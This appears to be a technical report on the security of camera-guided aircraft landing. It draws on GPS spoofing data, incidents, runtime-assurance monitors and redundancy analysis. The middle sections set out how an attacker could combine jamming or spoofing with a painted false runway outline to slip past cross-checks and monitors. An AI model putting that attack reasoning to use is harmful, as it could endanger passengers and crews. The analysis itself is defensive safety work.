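Spoofing began to seriously affect civil flights in September 2023, according to OpsGroup's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024). OpsGroup, an association of flight crews and operators, counted an average of 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. It put the total for July 15 to August 15 at 41,000.

Boeing's figures come from monitoring software on 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, these aircraft recorded a GPS event on 90,532 of their 305,510 flights, or about 30 percent. Of the affected flights, 72 percent lost GPS, 19 percent had position errors and 9 percent had time or date errors. The position-error group, about 17,000 flights, also includes cases where the receiver only reported poor vertical accuracy, so it is not a count of spoofing.

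Murphy reports that 92 percent of the affected flights recovered before landing. The other 8 percent, about 7,200 flights or roughly one in 42 of all flights in the data, landed with at least one symptom remaining.

Airlines' own data show a much lower rate than Boeing's. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Boeing's data imply about 213 flights with loss symptoms per 1,000, nearly four times as many. One likely reason is that most of Boeing's sample is long-haul aircraft, which cross more of the affected regions. Boeing also counts a low number of usable satellites as a loss symptom, so its definition may be broader than IATA's.

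The risk depends heavily on location. In Boeing's data, the interference rate was 77 percent in the airspace controlled from Ankara, 55 percent around Tel Aviv and 52 percent around Helsinki. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (July 2026) described such interference as part of the "operational reality" for many crews.

These records concern radio interference, and none of them describes an attack on a camera. They contain little about attacks designed to mislead a landing aircraft. *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* (Romano, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common spoofing patterns worldwide make the false position move in a circle. Images from a camera following a runway would contradict such a track within seconds. A false position that stayed 20 m to one side would be much harder to notice, and might never appear in the statistics.

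### Three incidents

In November 2025, some flights using satellite-based procedures to approach runway 10 at Delhi's main airport reported GPS spoofing. India's civil aviation minister confirmed this in a written reply to parliament on December 1, quoted by The Wire, and said the flights had used contingency procedures. Operations on the other runway ends continued normally because conventional navigation aids were available, according to News On AIR's *Civil Aviation Minister Informs Rajya Sabha of GPS Spoofing Near IGI Airport* (2025).

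News reports often connect these events with about 800 delayed flights, but that number doesn't measure the effect of spoofing, because the delays had at least one other cause. Outlook Business' *Delhi Airport GPS Spoofing Delays 800+ Flights* (2025) attributes them to a fault in the air traffic control system on November 7, although it also says that spoofing contributed to the disruption. NDTV's *GPS Spoofing Didn't Hit Flight Operations* reports the government's position that spoofing disrupted no flights.

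The minister's reply implies that runway 10 had no equivalent conventional aid available. An airline might especially want a camera for such a runway. But if spoofing or jamming made the satellite position unusable, the aircraft would have no precise radio reference to check the camera against.

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, in December 2024, killing 38 people. According to Kazakhstan's preliminary report, as summarized in Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash*, the aircraft lost GPS in Russian airspace, including over Grozny. The captain decided to return to Baku because of bad weather. The cockpit recorder then picked up two sounds from outside the aircraft, 24 seconds apart, and all three hydraulic systems failed soon after the first.

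OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash* says the later interim report concluded that "warhead elements" had presumably damaged the aircraft but could not establish their origin. The Kazakh investigation was still under way in March 2026. Lada.kz's *Россия и Азербайджан поставили точку в деле о крушении самолета AZAL* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan jointly attributed the crash to the unintended action of an air defense system in Russian airspace. The official findings so far confirm that the flight lost GPS, but they do not show that GPS interference caused the crash.

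A King Air on a medical flight crashed into a mountainside before dawn on May 14, 2026, while approaching Sierra Blanca Regional Airport in New Mexico. All four people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not determined the cause. Its preliminary report says that the US military was jamming GPS in the area during the flight, as it had announced.

When the crew of a medical plane reported GPS problems, the controller gave them headings toward an ILS approach and had the military stop jamming, according to the NTSB report described in WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The pilots later said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller allowed the jamming to resume. Shortly afterward, the aircraft struck a mountain at about 3,000 m above sea level. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference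 a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the report does not establish whether jamming contributed to the crash. Investigators were still examining that question in August, according to Walsh's *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (2026). The NTSB expects to publish its final report in 2027.

### Why jamming may be the easiest route

Jamming with deception probably requires the least skill because the jammer only has to make the satellite position unavailable, whereas a spoofed position has to keep agreeing with the false runway in the camera image as the aircraft moves. Jamming equipment is also common. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from the association of air traffic service providers, lists the military and personal privacy devices among the main sources of jamming. Personal privacy devices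 are small jammers that people use to avoid being tracked, although many places ban them.

CANSO says that avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. This detection may help an attacker who has also deceived the camera, because an aircraft with Thys and colleagues' dual system responds to jamming by switching to the camera.

The attacker may not need a jammer, because false markings stay in place. Someone who had altered a runway in a region with frequent interference could wait for an aircraft to arrive without a usable satellite position. Interference is common enough around Ankara and Tel Aviv that this would not be an unusual coincidence, though the rates are for whole regions and not particular runways.

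Interference long before the approach can also weaken the inertial check. IATA found that satellite receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. Inertial position typically drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, so without other corrections it could be wrong by more than 900 m after half an hour. With an error that large, the inertial check could not distinguish parallel runways 200 m apart or reveal a false outline 20 m to one side. Radio beacons can reduce this drift, but their distance measurements are too coarse to expose a 20 m offset reliably.

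This attack could fail in clear weather, because markings that mislead the network may be obvious to a pilot, and in fog, because the camera may not detect them. Requiring a second source for every camera landing would block the attack, but jamming alone could then prevent landings.

### Three hypothetical approaches

Suppose an aircraft is approaching a 45 m wide runway exactly on the centerline. An attacker makes one or more sources show it 20 m too far right. An autopilot that follows them steers 20 m left, which puts the left outer wheels off the pavement if they are 5 m from the middle of the aircraft. The sources have the same ordinary errors as in the earlier examples, with standard deviations of 2 m for the camera, 1.5 m for the satellite position and 2 m for the ILS.

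| False or missing sources | Result of the cross-checks | What the attacker must synchronize |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and ILS both false, camera correct | Alarm, but the camera appears to be at fault | Two radio signals with each other and with the aircraft's movement |
| Camera false, satellite signal jammed | No alarm about the camera unless an ILS or a recent inertial position is available | Only the period of jamming |
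| Camera, satellite and ILS all false | No alarm | Two radio signals with the aircraft's movement and the false markings |

When an attacker falsifies both the satellite position and the ILS, the combined test gives $q^2 = 73$, far above the threshold of 23, so the monitor detects the conflict. But the two falsified sources agree with each other, so the monitor excludes the camera, the only correct source. This exclusion increases the error from about 15 m, with all three sources blended, to the full 20 m.

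The inertial unit may prevent this mistake. If the autopilot moves the aircraft 20 m left over one minute, the camera and the inertial unit register a sideways speed of about 0.33 m/s. To hide that movement, the attacker has to make the satellite and ILS readings show the aircraft on the centerline throughout. A recently corrected inertial unit can easily detect the 0.33 m/s difference, unless the false satellite position has already affected it. A designer could also avoid counting the satellite receiver and the ILS as two independent votes, since a single radio attacker might reach both.

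Keeping the two signals in agreement is difficult because the ILS measures angles. With the localizer antenna 3.3 km beyond the threshold, an offset of 20 m corresponds to 0.09 degrees when the aircraft is 10 km before the threshold and 0.35 degrees at the threshold, so the attacker has to keep increasing the false angle during the approach while holding the satellite offset at 20 m. If the angle stayed at 0.35 degrees, the ILS would show an offset of about 80 m at the 10 km point and conflict with the satellite position. Both signals also have to change realistically when the aircraft turns.

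An attacker can jam satellite navigation and also deceive the camera by painting a full-size runway outline 20 m to the left of the real one, which makes the aircraft appear 20 m too far right. The outline passes the runway-shape check, gives the correct height, and moves through the image as a real runway would. If the runway has an ILS, a single comparison between it and the camera detects the offset more than 99 percent of the time.

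Without an ILS, detection depends on how long the satellite signal has been missing. If the inertial unit starts with an accurate position but has a sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s, a single comparison with the inertial position after one minute of jamming has about a 75 percent chance of catching the 20 m offset. After 150 seconds, the chance is only about 3 percent, and repeating the comparison adds little. The attacker therefore benefits from jamming early and does not need to know exactly where the aircraft is.

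If an attacker falsifies the camera, the satellite position and the ILS so that all three show the same 20 m offset, the residuals are no larger than on a normal approach. The cross-check is therefore no more likely than usual to raise an alarm, and the blended position is wrong by the full 20 m.

This is also the hardest attack to carry out. The painted outline fixes the camera's offset at 20 m, so the attacker has to adjust both radio signals to match it. The match does not have to be exact, since a single comparison rarely detects a 5 m mismatch. However, a test that adds up residuals over time could detect it much sooner.

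The satellite offset must also be in place before the camera finds the runway. If a sideways attack takes about as long to evade the inertial monitor as the vertical attack Tanıl and colleagues analyzed, it would take more than two minutes. With a camera that finds the runway 6 km before the threshold, the satellite attack would have to begin about 15 km from it. The attacker would also have to keep tracking the aircraft and continue the attack until landing.

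Existing studies cover only parts of this attack. Sathaye and colleagues falsified ILS signals in a flight simulator, and Tanıl and colleagues calculated the effect of satellite spoofing on an airliner. Romano and colleagues simulated satellite spoofing against a drone and found that some spoofing patterns made it crash, and that an independent heading source helped prevent this. These studies did not test whether an attacker could keep several false sources in agreement during a landing, so they do not show how likely the full attack is to succeed.

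Comparing nearby buildings in the camera image with a surveyed map could still reveal the false position, unless the attacker also falsified the surroundings or the map.

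## What the aircraft does when sources disagree: runtime assurance

An alarm makes an approach safer only if the aircraft then does something safer than following the camera. Runtime assurance is an architecture that sets this response in advance. A trusted monitor checks a function that engineers cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, and switches to a safe fallback when the function behaves incorrectly. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove how neural network controllers behave.

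### The parts of a runtime assurance system

The idea is older than today's neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 proposal in which a simple, well-verified controller protects a system from a more capable controller that is harder to verify. The standards organization ASTM published a version for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 as F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It defines five components:

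- The complex function does the main job but lacks the evidence of correctness that aviation normally requires.
- The input manager checks that incoming data are valid and consistent with one another.
- The safety monitor decides whether the system's behavior is still acceptable.
- The switch passes on exactly one output at a time and obeys only the monitor.
- The recovery function provides the fallback.

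In a camera landing system, the complex function is the network that finds the runway, and the cross-checks are part of the monitor. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If landing guidance requires the highest level, a second unverified network cannot serve as the monitor.

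The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and the inner one triggers the fallback. The gap between them has to cover the whole recovery, including the time to detect the problem, switch and correct the path. Suppose the outer limit is a sideways error of 10 m, an attack increases the error at 0.67 m/s, and the response takes six seconds. The error grows by 4 m in that time, so the monitor has to trigger the fallback at 6 m. The two-source test in the earlier example has a threshold of 11 m, so it could not keep the aircraft within the outer limit.

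ASTM also requires the designer to work out the system's coverage:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{M}} \cap D_{\text{RF}}$$

Here $D_{\text{M}}$ is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehavior, and $D_{\text{RF}}$ is the set in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only in conditions that belong to both sets. This rule is hard to meet in a camera landing because, as described earlier, jamming at an airport without an ILS can leave the aircraft with no monitor that can detect a sideways error. The approach is then outside the system's coverage, even if the camera works perfectly.

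The standard's main example is a system already in service on US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is treated as the complex function. The monitor compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, steers away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The system contains no neural network, so it is evidence that the architecture works, but not that it can monitor learned vision.

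### The taxiing experiments

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration closer to camera landing. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway or taxiway centerline, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, led the work and built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with funding from DARPA, the US defense research agency.

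Three monitors estimated the distance from the centerline without the network. The preferred one added up GPS velocity measurements. Another found the painted line with conventional image processing and took over when GPS was missing or less accurate. An inertial monitor was the last resort. A fourth monitor tested whether the current image resembled the network's training data, which helped the system decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

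The fallback had two steps, slowing down and stopping. Slowing helps because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. With braking at 2 m/s², an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop, and one at 5 m/s needs about 6 m. If the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the centerline, it moves 2.2 m sideways while stopping from 10 m/s and 0.5 m while stopping from 5 m/s. Slowing also gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often.

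The team tested the design with two deliberately poor networks, one trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon, the other trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no success or false-alarm rates, so the runs show that the architecture can catch a badly trained network but not how reliably.

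These results are weaker evidence about attacks. The image-processing monitor looks for the same painted line as the network, so a repainted line could mislead both. The image-processing monitor's estimate also resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates, so one false line could cause errors in all three monitors. This design is suited to catching a training defect, which affects only the network.

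Cofer raises the more general problem of whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because conventional software can find a nearby painted line and stopping requires no navigation. Neither advantage fully applies to an approach that begins several kilometers from the runway.

### When a go-around is a safe fallback

An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its usual fallback is a go-around. It adds power, climbs and follows a published path called the missed approach. Crews train for this maneuver, and it is normally much safer than continuing with guidance they don't trust. But a go-around does not always meet ASTM's requirements for a recovery function, which must be available when the monitor selects it, use only assured data, and keep the system within its safe limits.

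**Height.** An aircraft flying at 70 m/s on a 3-degree path descends at 3.7 m/s. If the alarm takes six seconds, the most that the Category I requirements allow, the aircraft loses 22 m before anyone responds. It loses another 11 m in the three seconds the crew and engines take to respond, and about 3 m while leveling off at a moderate 0.2 g. The total is 36 m, so if the error appears at a height of 60 m, the aircraft descends to 24 m before it climbs. If the error appears below 36 m, the wheels will touch the ground before the aircraft can climb, which is usually survivable on a runway but much more dangerous on the grass beside it.

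Airliners normally plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel remaining. If another approach takes 15 minutes, an aircraft with only that reserve left has fuel for two more attempts. Repeating a camera approach to a repainted runway will produce the same alarm, so the crew needs a different landing aid, runway or airport. When none is within reach, landing with the best remaining source may be less dangerous than climbing away, so the crew should be able to override an automatic go-around.

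Over flat ground, a crew can climb straight ahead using only attitude, heading, airspeed and altitude. In a valley, the missed approach may require a turn at a particular point. If the aircraft finds that point by satellite navigation, and spoofing caused the alarm, the go-around will follow the same false position. The requirement for assured data does not necessarily prevent this, because "assured" describes how rigorously engineers developed and checked a source, and a certified receiver can work as designed and still pass on a spoofed position.

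An inertial unit can often fill this gap because a climb needs less precision than a landing. At the typical drift given earlier, its position error grows by 90 m in three minutes, which is acceptable on many missed approaches. The error may be too large if the aircraft had already lost satellite navigation half an hour earlier.

| Situation when the alarm sounds | Possible fallback | What could defeat it |
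|---|---|---|
| The crew clearly sees the runway | Land by eye | Too little time to correct the path |
| The ILS works and agrees with the inertial unit | Continue on the ILS | A radio attack on the ILS |
| Fog, flat ground and enough fuel | Go around on inertial heading and pressure altitude | An alarm that comes too low |
| Mountains, with a satellite-based missed approach | Go around on inertial position or ground beacons | An inertial position that has drifted or that spoofing has corrupted |
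| Too little fuel for another approach | Land with the most reliable remaining source | No reliable source left |

A designer can deal with the mountain case before the flight by allowing camera approaches only where the crew can fly the missed approach without satellite navigation. Drones need a stricter version of this rule. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot design in which the pilot is a second fallback behind the automatic one, and a drone without a remote pilot doesn't have that second fallback.

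### Three monitors for runway detection

The fallback also depends on a monitor that catches most errors without constantly interrupting good approaches. Dario and colleagues measured both on runway images, using three monitors in sequence:

1. An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fit a normal approach.
2. An unusual-image monitor measures brightness, color saturation, edges and a statistical measure of detail, and rejects images with values that are rare in the training data.
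3. A model-behavior monitor examines numbers inside the network, and rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges seen in correct detections.

Researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a false detection. Without monitors, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of images.

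The table gives results as percentages of all test images. Safety gain is the share of images on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the image. Remaining hazard is the share on which the network was wrong but the monitor accepted the image, and availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor rejected the image. The last column, calculated here for comparison, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

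| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Unusual images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Model behavior | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

The three monitors together removed almost half of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all images. Among the images they accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7 percent of the time, only slightly less often than with no monitor. The first two did little better than chance at picking out errors, though their purpose is to reject conditions the network wasn't designed or trained for, even when its output is correct. The model-behavior monitor did almost twice as well as chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability these monitors allow is still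 too low for safety-critical use.

A second experiment damaged images in five ways (brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths. None of the damage was adversarial, meaning designed to mislead the network. The unusual-image monitor removed every error under the strongest noise, but only by rejecting every image. It was much less effective against medium "frosted" blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and 27.5 percent still got through when the model-behavior monitor was used alongside it.

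The paper relies on the model-behavior monitor to catch adversarial attacks, because attacked images can look normal and still cause errors. The experiments do not test whether the monitor can do this. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent. A cleanly painted false runway might not disturb the network's internal values, since the network would be correctly detecting something that looks like a runway.

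The operating-conditions monitor would not reliably catch it either. It takes the aircraft's position from a source such as GPS and accepts any position within 4 degrees of the centerline. That allows an offset of almost 390 m at the far end of the approach and about 10 m at the near end. A false satellite position 20 m to one side would therefore pass until the last few hundred meters. A spoofer could also move the reported position outside the permitted region and make the monitor reject a camera that is working correctly.

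### When the camera is itself the fallback

The dual-navigation design of Thys and colleagues, described earlier, runs satellite and camera navigation side by side, with the camera as the fallback. Under current rules, losing satellite navigation during a satellite-guided approach triggers an alert and a missed approach. With this design, the aircraft instead lands using the camera.

Thys and colleagues keep the two solutions separate so that the satellite branch's established safety case still holds. If one filter blended all the sensors, camera faults would use up part of the permitted risk, and the satellite system would have to meet a stricter limit.

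The risk budget starts from a target of one destroyed aircraft per 100 million approaches. Thys and colleagues assume ten incidents for every accident, which raises the allowance to 1 in 10 million, and divide that equally between misleading guidance and lost guidance. They then adjust each half for the crew's ability to recover:

$$5 \times 10^{-8} \times 7 = 3.5 \times 10^{-7}, \qquad 5 \times 10^{-8} \times 2{,}000 = 10^{-4}$$

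The permitted risk of misleading guidance per approach includes $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for causes outside the aircraft, such as signal interference or a misleading scene. The permitted risk of lost guidance includes $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for the same causes.

The camera's benefit is in the second budget. Guidance now disappears only if both branches fail together. Weather and false alarms may remove the camera on 8 percent of approaches, so the satellite signal may fail on 1 in 1,000:

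$$0.08 \times 10^{-3} = 8 \times 10^{-5}$$

With the camera, the design tolerates 12.5 times as many satellite failures as it would if the satellite signal alone had to meet the $8 \times 10^{-5}$ limit. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the failures are independent.

The published design switches sources based on whether satellite service is available and does not test whether the satellite and camera solutions agree. The aircraft can therefore keep following a spoofed receiver that still reports a valid position, even when the camera shows a different one. After jamming, the camera takes over with no satellite position to check it. The remaining checks use the runway landmarks, the inertial unit and the barometric altimeter. They can miss a full-size runway outline to one side of the real runway, especially because the camera continually corrects the inertial position.

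A designer could improve this design without giving up its benefit. While both branches work, the monitor can compare them and bar the camera from taking over if they have recently disagreed. When the satellite signal disappears, the monitor can start a separate inertial solution from the last trusted position and keep the camera from correcting it. With the earlier figures, the threshold for comparing the camera with that solution rises only from 11 m to 11.5 m over the last 15 seconds of the approach, the only part the continuity requirement covers. A short time limit on camera-only guidance would therefore preserve most of the design's benefit. An aircraft that lost satellite navigation earlier would use the ILS or go around.

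The design also does not show the crew which branch is active. If they knew that guidance now came from the camera alone, they could look for the real runway sooner and prepare to go around.

### How many alarms are genuine

Crews will judge an alarm partly by how often it turns out to be right. If the monitor catches every attack, the share of alarms that come from attacks is approximately

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_f}$$

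where $p_a$ is the rate of attacks per approach and $p_f$ the rate of false alarms. Nobody knows the real attack rate. Suppose it is one in 100 million approaches, with one false alarm in 10,000. Then only about one alarm in 10,000 is due to an attack. At the 3 percent false-alarm rate that Thys and colleagues accept for the camera, the figure is one in 3 million.

The alarm is still useful. If crews ignored every alarm and every attack destroyed an aircraft, attacks alone would use up the entire accident target of one per 100 million approaches. A crew that continues after an alarm accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the approach is under attack, which is 10,000 times the target. A go-around takes extra time and fuel, but it is usually the better choice even when the alarm is probably false.

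Thys and colleagues assume that accidental camera faults affect 1.6 approaches in 10,000. If the monitor catches them all, about 60 percent of alarms reflect a real fault, although hardly any reflect an attack. The cockpit message should therefore tell the crew that camera guidance is unreliable, and people on the ground should determine the cause.

The false-alarm rate matters more for trust than the attack rate does. If 3 percent of approaches triggered a false alarm, a pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would see 12 a year, which could easily teach a crew to distrust the monitor. At 1 in 10,000, the same pilot would see one every 25 years. That would not teach distrust, but crews would need training for a warning that most of them have never seen.

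Reports from several aircraft are much stronger evidence than one alarm because an altered runway affects every aircraft that uses it. If false alarms are independent, the chance that two consecutive aircraft both have one is 1 in 100 million. That equals the assumed attack rate, so after two alarms in a row, an attack is about as likely as coincidence. After a third, an attack would be about 10,000 times as likely. But an outdated database or freshly repainted markings would also affect every aircraft, so repeated alarms show that something is wrong at the runway, but not that it was deliberate. Either way, the airport should inspect the markings and suspend camera approaches.

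### Attackers who only want to force go-arounds

An attacker needs much less skill to close a runway by triggering alarms than to cause an undetected error, and a crude change to the markings may be enough to set them off. If 30 aircraft land each hour and every one goes around, 15 will have rejoined the queue after half an hour, all with less fuel.

ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent the system from switching rapidly between the complex function and the fallback. An attacker who can trigger alarms deliberately could exceed a rate measured in ordinary service, and could also vary a radio signal around the alarm threshold so that guidance alternates between sources. The standard allows the monitor to return control to the complex function once it behaves acceptably again, which suits a taxiing aircraft that has slowed down. On final approach, it would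 be safer to keep a rejected camera out of use until the aircraft has landed or started a new approach.

Having more than one fallback protects better than raising the alarm threshold, because aircraft with a working ILS or a clear view of the runway can still land. If a go-around is the only response, an attacker could use it as the first step of a larger attack. In mountains, for example, an attacker who spoofs the satellite position could trigger the alarm and make the crew fly the missed approach using the same false position.

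## Dissimilar redundancy in safety assessment when failures are deliberate

Before a camera landing system can be used on passenger flights, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that dangerous combinations of failures are rare enough. The usual argument relies on dissimilar redundancy, which means using channels that differ in design or physical principle so that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. Engineers support the argument by multiplying the channels' small failure probabilities, but this calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and a deliberate attack can make that assumption false.

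### Failure classes and the one-in-a-billion target

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment for airliners, classifies failures by their effect and sets a limit for each class. The last column of the table shows the design assurance level (DAL) that engineers usually assign to equipment whose failure would have that effect. Level A requires the most rigorous development and testing.

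| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
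| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion figure to a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

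In addition to a low probability of catastrophic failure, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any single component can fail, however reliable it is.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, engineers draw a fault tree, which starts from the bad outcome and works back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough, their small probabilities approximately add. If several must happen together, the probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. The standards body SAE describes this method in ARP4761A and the wider development process in ARP4754B. EASA's AMC 25.1309 is the European counterpart to the FAA guidance, and EASA has worked to keep it consistent with the SAE documents.

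### Two channels with a shared cause

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies this process to a neural network that detects runways, arriving at DAL C and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Suppose a landing system has two channels that each meet this figure, and an accident happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 approach in 100 million. On two-hour flights with one approach each, this is 5 in a billion per flight hour, five times the limit. A third independent channel would bring the figure far below the limit.

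Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that affects every channel. If $c$ is the probability of the shared cause, $q$ the probability that a channel fails for its own reasons, and $n$ the number of channels, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx c + q^n$$

With $c = 10^{-6}$ and $q \approx 10^{-4}$, the shared cause dominates as soon as there are two channels.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 1 percent of failures are shared |
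|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

The third channel adds almost nothing, and the result is about 500 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Making each channel more reliable doesn't help either unless it also reduces the shared cause.

Engineers look for such causes in a common-cause analysis, which has three parts. A zonal analysis checks what is installed close together, so that one leaking pipe, for example, cannot disable two computers. A particular-risks analysis considers outside events such as bird strikes, fires and burst tires. A common-mode analysis looks for shared designs, parts, software or maintenance errors. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed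 because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The FAA defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the designer cannot show to be independent. If one worn marking could mislead two networks in a camera system, the designer would have to treat both errors as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic.

However, the same guidance defines external events to include runway conditions but not "sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The safety assessment therefore covers a badly repainted runway, unless someone painted it that way on purpose.

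### The argument for dissimilar channels

The case for multiplying the channels' failure probabilities rests on four premises:

1. Failures happen at random.
2. Engineers know how often each channel fails.
3. A failure in one channel does not make a failure in the other more likely.
4. Channels of different designs have different weaknesses, so one cause rarely defeats both.

An attack is not random, because the attacker chooses when it happens and can wait until one of the channels is out of service.

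Failure rates are uncertain even for accidents. Thys and colleagues based their camera fault rate of 1.6 in 10,000 approaches on an earlier paper's suggested figure of 1 in 10,000, which they raised slightly to be cautious. Flight experience could eventually replace that guess, but it would be much less useful for estimating the rate of attacks, which can change suddenly. Attacks on a weakness that nobody has exploited in ten million approaches could become common within weeks after someone publishes instructions.

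Failures of the two channels are not independent, because one person can plan attacks on both. Someone who has altered the runway markings has a reason to interfere with any sensor that would reveal the change, so an attack on one channel makes an attack on the other more likely. The calculation for four runway corners is wrong for the same reason.

The idea that different designs have different weaknesses remains the most valid part of the case for dissimilar redundancy when failures are deliberate. An attacker who fakes a radio signal to match false runway markings needs more access, equipment and skill than one who only repaints the runway. Each extra requirement excludes some attackers and gives defenders another chance to catch the rest.

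A second channel provides a substantial benefit against a deliberate attacker, but a much smaller one than the fault tree suggests. Suppose a capable attacker has a 50 percent chance of misleading the camera and, after doing so, a 20 percent chance of producing a matching radio signal. The second channel then reduces the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 10 percent, a factor of 5, whereas multiplying accidental failure rates would have predicted a factor of 10,000.

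The benefit of redundancy also depends on how the channels differ. Thys and colleagues suggest carrying three optical sensors to keep the camera function available. That helps when water covers one lens, but all three sensors would capture the same altered runway.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have long had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the versions will have different weaknesses. Airbus used this method for the system that controls the A310's slats and flaps. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The aircraft could still fly and land safely without it.

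Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile based on simulated radar data. Each version first passed 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

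Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent at the measured rates. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on the same 323. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

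Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked a way that three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that certain parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. A distant runway only a few pixels wide could likewise be hard for any neural network.

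The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. It also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same input with different wrong answers, which a cross-check might catch. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, not that redundancy is useless.

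Testing cannot easily show that a particular aircraft's redundant channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires, on the order of one per billion hours. A thousand test systems running continuously would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours.

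### Networks that share a weakness

Making the second channel truly different is especially hard for vision. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, so the second visual channel is likely to be another network.

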